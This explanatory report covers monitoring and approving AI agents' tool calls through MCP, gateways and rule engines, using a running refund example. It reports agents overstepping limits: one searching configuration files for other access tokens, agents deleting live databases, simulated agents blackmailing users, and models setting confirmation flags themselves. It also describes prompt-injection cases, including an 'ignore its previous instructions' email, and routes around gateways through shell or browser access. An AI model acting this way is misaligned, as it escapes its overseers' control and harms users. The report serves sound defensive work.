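# Monitoring and approving the actions of general-purpose AI agents that use many third-party tools

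## What an agent's tool calls are and why they are checked

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that works through a task by operating other software. It can send an email, change a customer's record or pay an invoice itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an employee gives an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip, and the agent reads them, picks out the amounts and vendors, and files each expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the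 company's expense policy before it tries again.

Agents are hard to supervise because nobody specified that last step in advance. A company can test a fixed script and then largely trust it, but the people responsible for an agent often learn what it will do only when it is about to do it. Much of the oversight therefore happens one action at a time. A program or a person reviews a proposed action, decides whether to allow it, and keeps a record.

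Agents act through tools, which are functions they can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on its underlying model, and that its tools determine whether it can cause harm by acting on that tendency. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in the study and 90% of the downloads, which helps explain why far more of the published evidence on oversight comes from coding agents than from agents that do office work.

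### The path of one call

In an invented example, a small company that sells lamps has an office agent that can reach five outside services: mail, a customer database, a payments service, a calendar, and a code host (the website that stores the source code of the company's web shop). An employee types, "Refund Maria Keller for the broken lamp and write to her." The agent needs at least four calls to look up the customer, read her complaint in the mailbox, issue the refund, and send a reply. The job doesn't require the calendar or the code host, but the agent could still call them.

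A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Without its housekeeping fields, the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "88317",
      "amount": 48.00,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplies only the tool's name and the arguments, which does not itself move any money. The host application, which runs the model and is the program the employee works in, receives the proposed call and can forward it, refuse it or ask the employee first. A forwarded call goes to a tool server, a program (often a third party's) that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. Here the server instructs the payments service to return 48 euros. It then sends back a result, perhaps one line confirming the refund, and the host adds that result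 to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

The tool call does not include the reason for the refund or any of the employee's words, and it does not show whether order 88317 belongs to Maria Keller. A program that sees only this call can enforce a limit of 100 euros, but it cannot tell whether the refund is going to the right person.

### The Model Context Protocol

Most agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic later donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra's *A More Predictable Release Cycle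 for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the host runs a separate connecting component, called a client, for each tool server. Each server gets only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. So at the lamp company, the payments server doesn't receive the employee's instruction or the complaint. The host has both, along with the proposed call.

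A client asks each server for its list of tools before it calls any of them. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The model chooses among tools largely by reading these descriptions, so text that an outside company wrote affects what the agent does. The list may also change over time.

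An entry may carry annotations, labels that a server attaches to its own tools. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) described the four behavioural annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool reaches an open world of outside parties. If `create_refund` arrives without annotations, a client should by default assume that it changes things, perhaps destructively, that repeating the call may have a further effect, and that it deals with outsiders. The label about repetition is useful for payments. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that running an operation twice has the same effect as running it once. A retry after a lost reply could therefore refund the lamp twice unless the software on either side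 guards against it.

All four labels are hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An application that skips its confirmation prompt because of a read-only label is relying on whoever wrote the label to have described the tool accurately.

Servers can also ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. The MCP documentation gives two uses for it, getting more information and confirming an action. The payments server could ask, "Return 48 euros to Maria Keller?" Since the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the server does this by answering the call with a notice that it needs input. The host shows the question, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026),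 the user can accept, decline, or cancel by dismissing the question without choosing. A server can ask through a form in the host application or send the user to a web page, and it must use the web page for secrets such as passwords and payment credentials. It may use only the modes that the host supports, and some hosts support neither.

A person may see the refund before it happens, but the protocol doesn't guarantee it. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol specification still has the wording that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. In internet standards, MUST marks an obligation and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The specification uses MUST for the rule about untrusted annotations but only SHOULD for the human who can refuse, and the same page leaves the form of user interaction entirely to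 the application. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no approval step by default in 32 of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits.

### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its own agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's account of a safety feature in its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

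The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The office agent would be overeager if it noticed that Maria Keller's previous order had arrived late and refunded that one too. Anthropic considers these actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

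An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might assume a shared resource is a test copy, or pick the wrong one of two customers named Maria Keller. The damage can be large. Stein cites agents in production use that deleted live databases.

Prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads, intended to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of five allied countries, describes phishing emails that get a mail-reading agent to download malware. The lamp company cannot keep strangers' text away from its agent, because the agent has to read the complaint, which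 a stranger wrote, to do its job.

The last case is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The clearest examples are from simulations, and Stein reports that agents in some of them blackmailed their users. In the same post on auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice at the time. That assessment may already need some qualification, because in August 2026 ASD (2026) connected an incident with goal misalignment and warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. Whether such a shortcut counts as misalignment or overeagerness depends partly on how the terms are defined.

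An observer often cannot tell from a tool call what caused it. A refund on the wrong order looks the same whether the agent confused two customers or followed an instruction hidden in an email. Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. I think that holds at the moment of the call, but reviewers still need different information to detect different causes. They have to know what the user asked for to recognise an overeager action, and they have reason to look harder at what follows if they know that an outsider's text has entered the conversation.

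The list covers agents that propose the wrong call, but it omits a risk for agents that depend on outside services. A tool server can cause harm even when the agent's proposal was sensible, if the server misdescribes its tool or its owner changes what the tool does.

### Classification, approval and logging

Oversight of tool calls has three layers. One of them, classification, sorts proposed calls by how much harm they could do, to decide which run immediately, which need review and which the system refuses. This saves attention for the calls that need it. Anthropic's Claude applications let users make a simple version of this choice themselves. For example, a user can let the agent read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

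Approval is a decision on a particular call, and it must come from someone or something other than the model that proposed the call. The approver may be a person or a reviewer model, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action before it runs. Some tools require the caller to set a confirmation flag before they delete anything, but Yao and colleagues do not count the flag as confirmation if the model can set it itself. The joint guidance singles out actions "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive) for human approval, and its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

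Logs record what the agent proposed, who or what allowed it, and what the tool server returned. People can use these logs to reconstruct an incident, repair what they can, and correct the rules that let the action through. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, and it recommends logging actions so that their sequence can be traced across sessions. In July 2026, ASD also recommended comprehensive logging, along with human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring of tool use (ASD, 2026).

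At the lamp company, classification might let the agent look up the customer and read the complaint without review. The refund would go to the employee, who would see the name, the order and the amount. A reviewer model might check the reply to Maria Keller, and the log would record all four calls.

These checks also happen at different times. Only a check before an action can prevent it. Checks during a run follow the sequence of calls, because steps that look harmless one at a time may not be harmless together. Reading the customer database and sending an email are both routine, but an email to an unknown address just after a large database query is worth checking. Anthropic's auto mode has two checks during a run. It scans tool results for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them, and it stops the agent and turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in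 total. Checks afterwards, such as a weekly reading of the log, can find the refund that went to the wrong Maria Keller and may help prevent similar mistakes.

### Why a sandbox cannot contain a payment

Another protection for coding agents is the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can reach. Sandboxes suit coding agents because much of the agents' work is local. If an agent ruins the files in its project folder, the damage is limited to that folder, and the developer can restore an earlier version from version control, the system that keeps the history of the code. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the reviewer model, and Anthropic notes that people can review those edits through version control. Anthropic also acknowledges that anything requiring network access breaks the sandbox's isolation.

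The office agent's work consists almost entirely of such exceptions. The refund takes effect on the payments company's computers and the reply arrives in Maria Keller's inbox, both outside any sandbox on the employee's machine. Blocking the connection to the payments server would stop the agent from making any refunds. An ordinary sandbox restricts where a program can connect, so it can't separate a refund of 48 euros from one of 4,800 euros when both go to the same address. The danger here is in the arguments of a call to a permitted destination, such as the refund amount.

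Isolation is still useful. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recommend network controls or sandboxing, rather than annotations, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. A closed network would stop the agent from posting the customer database to an attacker's website, but not from emailing the same records through the company's own mail service.

The company also has no reliable equivalent of version control for undoing these actions. A database may keep old versions of a record, but the company cannot take back an email a customer has read, and it may have to ask her to return a mistaken refund. It can limit the loss by giving the agent a payments credential that works only for small refunds, in line with ASD's advice to keep permissions to the minimum the task requires. A small refund to the wrong customer will still go through unless a check catches it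 before the payments server acts.

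## Where the check is placed: the application, a gateway or the tool server

The refund call travels from the host application to the payments server and on to the payments service, and software at each of those points could stop it. The lamp company can also add a gateway, a program between agents and tool servers that can inspect, block and log every call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent that chooses an action, the user who asked for it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The software at each point therefore has different information about the refund, and the company controls some points more than others.

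| Place | What a check there can use | What it lacks | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host application | The user's instruction, the conversation, the proposed call and its arguments | What the tool server really does; calls by agents in other applications | The application's developer, and whoever sets its options |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments and results for every agent connected to it | Usually the conversation; any action that takes another route | The company that runs the agents |
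| Tool server | The arguments, and the records of the service behind it | The user's instruction; calls to other servers; whether the host has prompted | The server's author, often a third party |
| Outside service | The account, the operation and its actual effect | Usually the agent and the person behind the request | The service's owner; the company sets permissions on its own account |

### The host application

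The host holds the whole conversation, so it is the best place to notice that the agent proposed two refunds when the employee asked for one. It can also limit which tools the model may use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a host that connects to Google's Gmail server. A typical host would show the model every tool on the server's list, which could include one that deletes every message. Metere's host keeps its own list of allowed tools for that server, such as searching threads and creating drafts, and refuses any other tool before sending a network request.

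A host can apply one set of rules to everything its agent does. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) puts local tools, plugins, tool servers and sub-agents behind a single permission layer, so a shell command and a refund go through the same check.

A check placed in the application runs inside the same program as the agent. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues that an attacker who compromises that program also compromises its permission system. The application also has no information about agents elsewhere in the company, and its only evidence of what a tool such as `create_refund` will do is the tool server's own description.

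### The tool server and the outside service

The payments server can look up order 88317 before it acts. It can include the customer's name from the order when it asks the employee to confirm, so she would notice if the order belonged to someone else. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and it lets them offer fewer tools to a caller whose credentials permit less. But the payments server doesn't receive the employee's instruction or the agent's calls to the mailbox. The server's author also decides what it checks, so the lamp company can't add a 100-euro limit unless the author offers one.

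The payments service is the last place to check a payment before the money moves. A cap on the company's account applies whether the request came through a gateway, a script or a web browser, which no other placement can ensure. But the service usually lacks context. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how tool servers identify their callers, backend systems authorise requests solely on the tool server's identity and have no information about the agent behind them or its intent. If all the staff's agents share one payments server and one credential, the service can't give the finance manager's agent a higher limit than an intern's.

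An approval can also become outdated before the service acts on it. A manager might approve the refund at ten o'clock and withdraw approval five minutes later, after learning that Maria Keller has already received a new lamp. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes that when the service commits an effect, it check that a current justification still authorises exactly that effect. This takes integration work, because the application has to identify which facts the approval depends on and whom the service should trust to confirm them.

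### One call through a gateway

A gateway lets the company write the rules for all its agents in one place. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven products, among them LiteLLM and Amazon's AgentCore. Some give the agent the full list of tools from every connected server, while others give it a few tools for searching that list. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released as open source in April, is a well-documented example. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for the toolkit, defines three lists of tool names. The lamp company might fill them in like this:

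```python
denied_tools    = ["delete_customer"]
allowed_tools   = ["find_customer", "search_mail",
                   "create_refund", "send_email"]
sensitive_tools = ["create_refund"]
```

The gateway first has to intercept the call. In *Mandato* (2026), another gateway design, the host connects to the gateway as though it were the tool server, and the gateway opens its own connection to the real one. The company changes an address and leaves the agent and the server as they are. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a tool hidden from the agent's list still needs a check on each call if it remains callable.

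Next, the gateway identifies the requester. It must get the identity from outside the call's arguments, because the model writes those and could otherwise choose which policy applies to it. In Kodathala's gateway, every user message carries a cryptographic signature, and the host must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call. This ties each call to a person, so an email that claims to come from the company's owner gives the agent no extra authority.

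The gateway now evaluates its policy. Under Microsoft's specification, it first refuses any tool on the denied list, then any tool missing from the allowed list. For a sensitive tool such as `create_refund`, it requests approval through a function that the company supplies, and it refuses the call if there is no such function or the answer is still pending. Last, it checks whether the agent has used up its quota of calls. With the lists above, the customer lookup and the email to Maria Keller go through without approval, but a person must approve the refund.

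Because the lists contain only names, they can't distinguish a refund of 48 euros from one of 4,800. An amount limit needs a rule that reads the arguments, and Microsoft supports such rules in several policy languages. In the current MCP revision, a server can also mark arguments for the client to copy into the headers of its web request, where a gateway can read them without unpacking the message. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not for decimals, so an amount could be copied as a whole number of cents but not as the decimal `48.00`.

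The gateway then forwards the call or refuses it. Kodathala's gateway returns a refusal as a protocol error, so that the host cannot treat it as a result. Microsoft's gateway scans the tool server's reply for planted instructions, leaked credentials, personal data and suspicious links before the agent reads it. This gateway also records each decision with the time, agent, tool, arguments and reason.

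The specification requires the gateway to refuse a call if a component fails, but a missing policy does not count as a failure. An empty allowed list permits every tool that the company has not denied. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows everything when it has no policy loaded, even though a dashboard may show the agent as "governed". As of April 2026, the toolkit also judged each call separately, so it could not catch a harmful sequence of permitted calls. A gateway that handles all the calls does, however, have the information to connect them.

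Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the fully evaluated models refused 38% to 100% of the attacks, and with it no attack succeeded. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala designed both the gateway and the tests, so the results show that rules work when they are well matched to the attacks, but are weaker evidence that an ordinary company's rules will be. Kodathala also acknowledges that when an injected instruction stays within the user's own permissions, only the limits on arguments and call rates constrain it. The office agent is exposed to this risk because the employee is allowed to issue refunds.

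### Paths around a gateway

A gateway has no effect on actions that bypass it. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. An office agent with shell access could send a refund request straight to the payments service in one command if it found the credential. If it controlled a browser in which the employee was still logged in, it could open the payments website and click the refund button. In either case, the gateway would receive no call to `create_refund`.

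Agents can also bypass a network gateway by using local tool servers. A host can start one as a process on the employee's machine and exchange messages with it directly, so the messages never pass through the gateway. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor also found servers outside the central inventory. The share of people with a server installed may well be lower among staff who don't write software.

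Kodathala proposes three remedies: a program that checks the host's configuration for overlapping tools, a network that blocks outgoing connections except those to the gateway, and credentials that stay at the gateway. Keeping the credentials there probably matters most for the office agent, because a shell command without the payments key cannot make a refund. *Mandato* has the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. The lamp company can set this up on servers it runs itself, but it usually can't require it of an outside payments company.

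None of this stops an agent in a logged-in browser, because it has the employee's own access. The company has to withhold browser control or give the agent a separate account with low limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise treats the gateway as an addition to the backend's own authorisation, not a replacement for it.

### What tool servers do by default

A company that configures nothing relies on the defaults of its host and tool servers. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured both sets of defaults from source code.

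The researchers began with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these they took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers read 366 of the flagged tools closely and classed 269 as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The lamp company's refund and email tools would both count as destructive by that definition.

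They sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does before the action runs:

| Server-side confirmation | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no "destructive" annotation | 70% |
| A "destructive" annotation only | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host cannot relay it | 0.2% |
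| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The top two rows give the main result, that about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation.

Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 95% of the tiers. Two people also labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and their tiers matched the models' on 58. The people agreed with the models on whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The models labelled the other five destructive, but the people considered those actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless, so the study probably overcounts destructive tools somewhat. The two models also assigned the right tier to all 24 tools and 30 synthetic servers for which the researchers knew the answer.

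The flagging program was a larger source of error. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. The estimates above account for the missed tools. The 90% figure has a confidence interval of 82% to 95%, but the share with neither confirmation nor annotation could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

### Fail-open and fail-closed servers

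When the host cannot relay a server's request for a person's consent, a fail-open server proceeds with the action and a fail-closed server refuses. Yao and colleagues read all 36 repositories in the sample that mention elicitation and found 168 tools that by default request confirmation before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request, 38 of these tools refuse, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a confirmation flag that the model can set.

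One server in the registry asks the user before deleting a database, but deletes it without asking if the host does not support elicitation, the relaying of a server's questions to the user. By default, Cline, a coding assistant, and LibreChat, a chat application, neither relay these questions nor prompt before a tool call, so their users could lose a database without being asked.

The protocol does not specify whether the host or the server should ask the user for approval, or whether a server that cannot reach the user should proceed or refuse. It also gives the server no way to find out whether the host has already asked. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The makers of developer kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kit. Each choice is reasonable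 if the other side asks for confirmation, but neither side can check whether the other does.

### What host applications do by default

The 41 open-source hosts in the study are 25 applications and 16 developer kits. An AI coding agent traced how each host's source code handles an ordinary tool call, and a second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and got the same result every time. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a reviewer model. The other 32, including all 16 kits, have no approval step by default. In 39 of the 41 hosts, a "destructive" annotation changes nothing, so tools that rely on the annotation alone are hardly better protected than tools without one.

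Approval steps appear to be less common in software for office work than in software for coding. In the study's list of hosts, three of the 11 command-line and code-editor applications lack an approval step, compared with 13 of the 14 others, which are mostly chat applications and workflow platforms. The division is rough, since the 14 include OpenHands, a coding agent, but it suggests that experience with coding assistants, which often prompt for approval, is a poor guide to the software in which an office agent is likely to run.

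Developers who build on a kit have to add the approval step themselves. Seven of the kits offer an approval option that is off by default, five offer a general hook that runs before each call, and four offer neither. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reported a similar finding for three widely used kits, LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex. These kits may check that the arguments have the right form, but by default they don't check the values against a policy. A refund of 4,800 euros would pass because 4,800 is a valid number. Microsoft offers integrations of its toolkit for LangGraph and LlamaIndex, but developers have to install these too.

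Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found similar results in a larger independent study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They used a language model to classify 1,723 applications from GitHub and found a blocking approval step in 37.2%, a list that enables or disables servers or tools in 77.2%, and logging in 90.8%. One in five had neither an approval step nor such a list. The labels were 96.5% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, whereas Yao and colleagues applied a stricter test, whether one operates by default. By that test, eight of the 25 popular applications (32%) have a rule-based step, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

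### When neither side confirms

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. Across the 25 host applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval. The host's own prompt covered 31.9% of pairs and servers that ask the user covered only about 3%, so the result depends almost entirely on the host, and therefore on which hosts the researchers chose. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation for those. Because the percentages count pairs, a popular application has the same weight as an obscure one.

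The researchers tested what an attacker could do with such a gap by running five low-cost models in four developer kits with a test server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. One model never deleted the second note, while the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. Every attempted deletion succeeded when the server had only an annotation. When the server required a confirmation flag, the models often set it themselves, even if the planted text did not mention it. Stronger models might attempt the deletion less often, but neither the kits nor the annotation would stop one that tried.

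The researchers also calculated what would happen if everyone changed one default. These are the results for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
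| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying a server's approval questions to the user helps little, because few servers send any. If all destructive tools failed closed, none would run unapproved, but most would stop working because most hosts don't relay the questions. Servers would also refuse some calls that a person had already approved in the host, because they cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts should be able to declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody has been asked to approve the call.

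Prompting by default would close most of the gap, because hosts would then act on MCP's default assumption that a tool without annotations is destructive. The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which the server labels a destructive tool as read-only or non-destructive and does not itself confirm the action. Including the tools that the flagging program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Both figures assume honest servers, since a malicious one could avoid the prompt by mislabelling its tools.

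The drawback is a large number of unnecessary questions, which may lead people to approve without reading. The rise from 32.5% to 82.6% covers only harmless tools that the flagging program had marked as risky. Plain lookups without a read-only label would also trigger prompts. Yao and colleagues counted tools, not calls, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how many questions the lamp company's staff would face in a day.

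## How many actions there are and how rules sort them

Counts of actual calls come mostly from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other businesses build on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the lamp company's agent does routinely.

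The model Claude assigned all these labels, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the calls themselves. Claude had the agent's instructions and the conversation up to each call, but the researchers could not link separate requests into a session. They therefore analysed each action without knowing how it combined with others or whether somebody reviewed the result later. They also could not reliably separate real work from tests. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. "Involved" is also a loose term and does not mean that the person approved the action.

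About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. The share is probably higher for office agents. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. The data end in early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

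Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured downloads instead, counting each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The rise in action tools from 27% to 65% of use is therefore a rise in their share of installations, and an installed tool may run many times or never. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 tool servers. They leave out the ready-made connectors in chat applications, which many office workers are likely to use. Without weighting by downloads, action tools make up only 36% of the published tools.

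The two studies are compatible because most actions are easy to undo. Editing a file and refunding a customer both count as actions, but the edit is easier to undo. But the number of tools for less reversible actions has grown quickly. Stein found 47 public servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

### Attributes that make an action risky

Rules need some way to tell a file edit from a refund. Stein sorts tools by whether they read or act, how general they are, and how much is at stake in the occupations they support. The MCP annotations add whether a change is destructive and whether the tool reaches outside parties. For the lamp company, six attributes cover most of what matters:

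| Attribute | Lower risk | Higher risk | Where a rule can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or acting | Look up an order | Change an order | Usually the tool |
| Reversibility | Save a draft reply | Send the reply | The tool, and sometimes the timing |
| Narrow or general tool | A refund tool | Control of a web browser | The tool |
| Inside or outside the company | A message to a colleague | A message to an unknown address | The recipient argument |
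| Money or personal data | A refund of 5 euros | A refund of 4,800 euros, or an export of addresses | The amount, or the fields requested |
| Number of people affected | One customer | Every customer | The recipient or filter, often with a lookup |

Reading data can be risky, though many rule sets let agents do it freely. Claude scored groups of similar calls in Anthropic's sample from 1 to 10 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements, but the order makes sense because exposing a medical record to a stranger can't be undone the way a faulty fix can.

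Reversibility has several parts, and Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can describe it. An agent can safely repeat a deletion, but the company may be unable to recover the record. A correction may not reach everyone who acted on the mistake. If the office agent accidentally orders 500 glass shades and cancels an hour later, the cancellation withdraws the order, but somebody still has to pay for any glass the supplier has already cut. Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different tool, such as one that saves a draft, returns a quote or places a hold that expires.

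A general tool is harder to classify because its risk depends on what the agent does with it. A refund tool can only make refunds, but a browser lets an agent do whatever the logged-in employee can. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and servers that let agents act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads. Stein concludes that narrow tools are easier to govern.

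Averaging the six attributes into one score would hide some serious cases. An agent that reads the entire customer table uses a narrow tool, changes nothing and stays inside the company, so the call would have a low average even though it exposes every customer's personal data. Using the worst attribute to decide whether a call needs review is safer.

### Why a rule has to read the arguments

The last three attributes in the table depend mostly on the arguments. Here are three calls that the office agent could make to the same tool, `send_email`:

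```json
{"to": "maria.keller@example.com",
 "subject": "Your broken lamp"}

{"to": "all-customers@lamps.example",
 "subject": "Your broken lamp"}

{"to": "mk4471@example.net",
 "subject": "Your broken lamp",
 "attachments": ["customers.csv"]}
```

The first call sends the reply the employee requested. The second emails every customer about Maria Keller's lamp, and the third sends the customer database to an unknown address. If a rule that matches only the name `send_email` allows these calls, the database leaves the company. If the rule requires approval for them, the employee has to approve every routine reply.

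Sometimes even a call's arguments don't give a rule enough information. The address `all-customers@lamps.example` looks like any other unless the rule can look up how many people are on the list. A rule that checks the address in the third call needs the company's customer records to find that nobody in them uses it.

Tool names are also a poor guide to which tools are dangerous. Yao and colleagues used a program that flagged tools by looking for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "transfer" in their names, as well as destructive annotations, warnings in the descriptions and confirmation code. It flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools that it located in the researchers' check of 40 repositories. A company that writes rules from a list of alarming verbs, without reading what each tool does, may well miss a similar share.

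The arguments to a general tool can also be uninformative. If an agent controls a computer by mouse, its call may contain only "left click" and a position on the screen. The button at that position could open a help page or pay an invoice, and a rule based on the coordinates cannot distinguish the two. A rule can require approval for every click or leave the decision to someone who can see the screen.

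### How a rule engine decides

A rule engine is ordinary software that compares each proposed call with a list of patterns. Given the same rules and the same call, it returns the same answer, which a reviewer model may not. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a well-documented engine that also covers tools from MCP servers. The lamp company could write these rules for it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
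    "deny":  ["mcp__customers__delete_customer"],
    "ask":   ["mcp__payments__create_refund"],
    "allow": ["mcp__customers__find_*",
              "mcp__mail__search_mail",
              "mcp__payments__*"]
  }
}
```

Each name gives the server and then the tool, and an asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the engine checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The refund for Maria Keller matches no deny rule but matches both an ask rule and an allow rule, so the engine prompts the employee for approval. Because the deny rule names a whole tool, the engine blocks calls to `delete_customer` and also removes it from the list of tools that the model sees.

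Being more specific does not give a rule priority. If the company denied everything on the payments server, it could not restore refunds with a narrower allow rule. This makes exceptions awkward to write, but it also prevents anyone from accidentally cancelling a prohibition by adding an allow rule elsewhere.

Other products check the lists in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, then ask. With equivalent lists, the refund would match the allow rule before the engine reached the ask rule, so it would go through without anyone being asked to approve it. A company that copies its rules from one product to another therefore needs to test the calls that match more than one list.

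In Claude Code, a deny rule can use a wildcard to cover every tool on every MCP server, but an allow rule must name a particular server before the wildcard. This is sensible because an overly broad allow rule lets unreviewed actions through, whereas an overly broad deny rule blocks useful work. An allow rule for every tool on a payments server is still broad, and would cover a new payout tool if the payments company added one.

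### Limits on amounts and recipients

Claude Code's rule lists are less useful for arguments. The engine can compare a built-in tool's argument with an exact value or a text pattern, but only in deny and ask rules. For MCP tools, it accepts such a pattern only in a deny rule that the user supplies when starting the program, and it skips such a rule in a settings file. Patterns compare text, so they cannot express a numeric limit such as "more than 100 euros".

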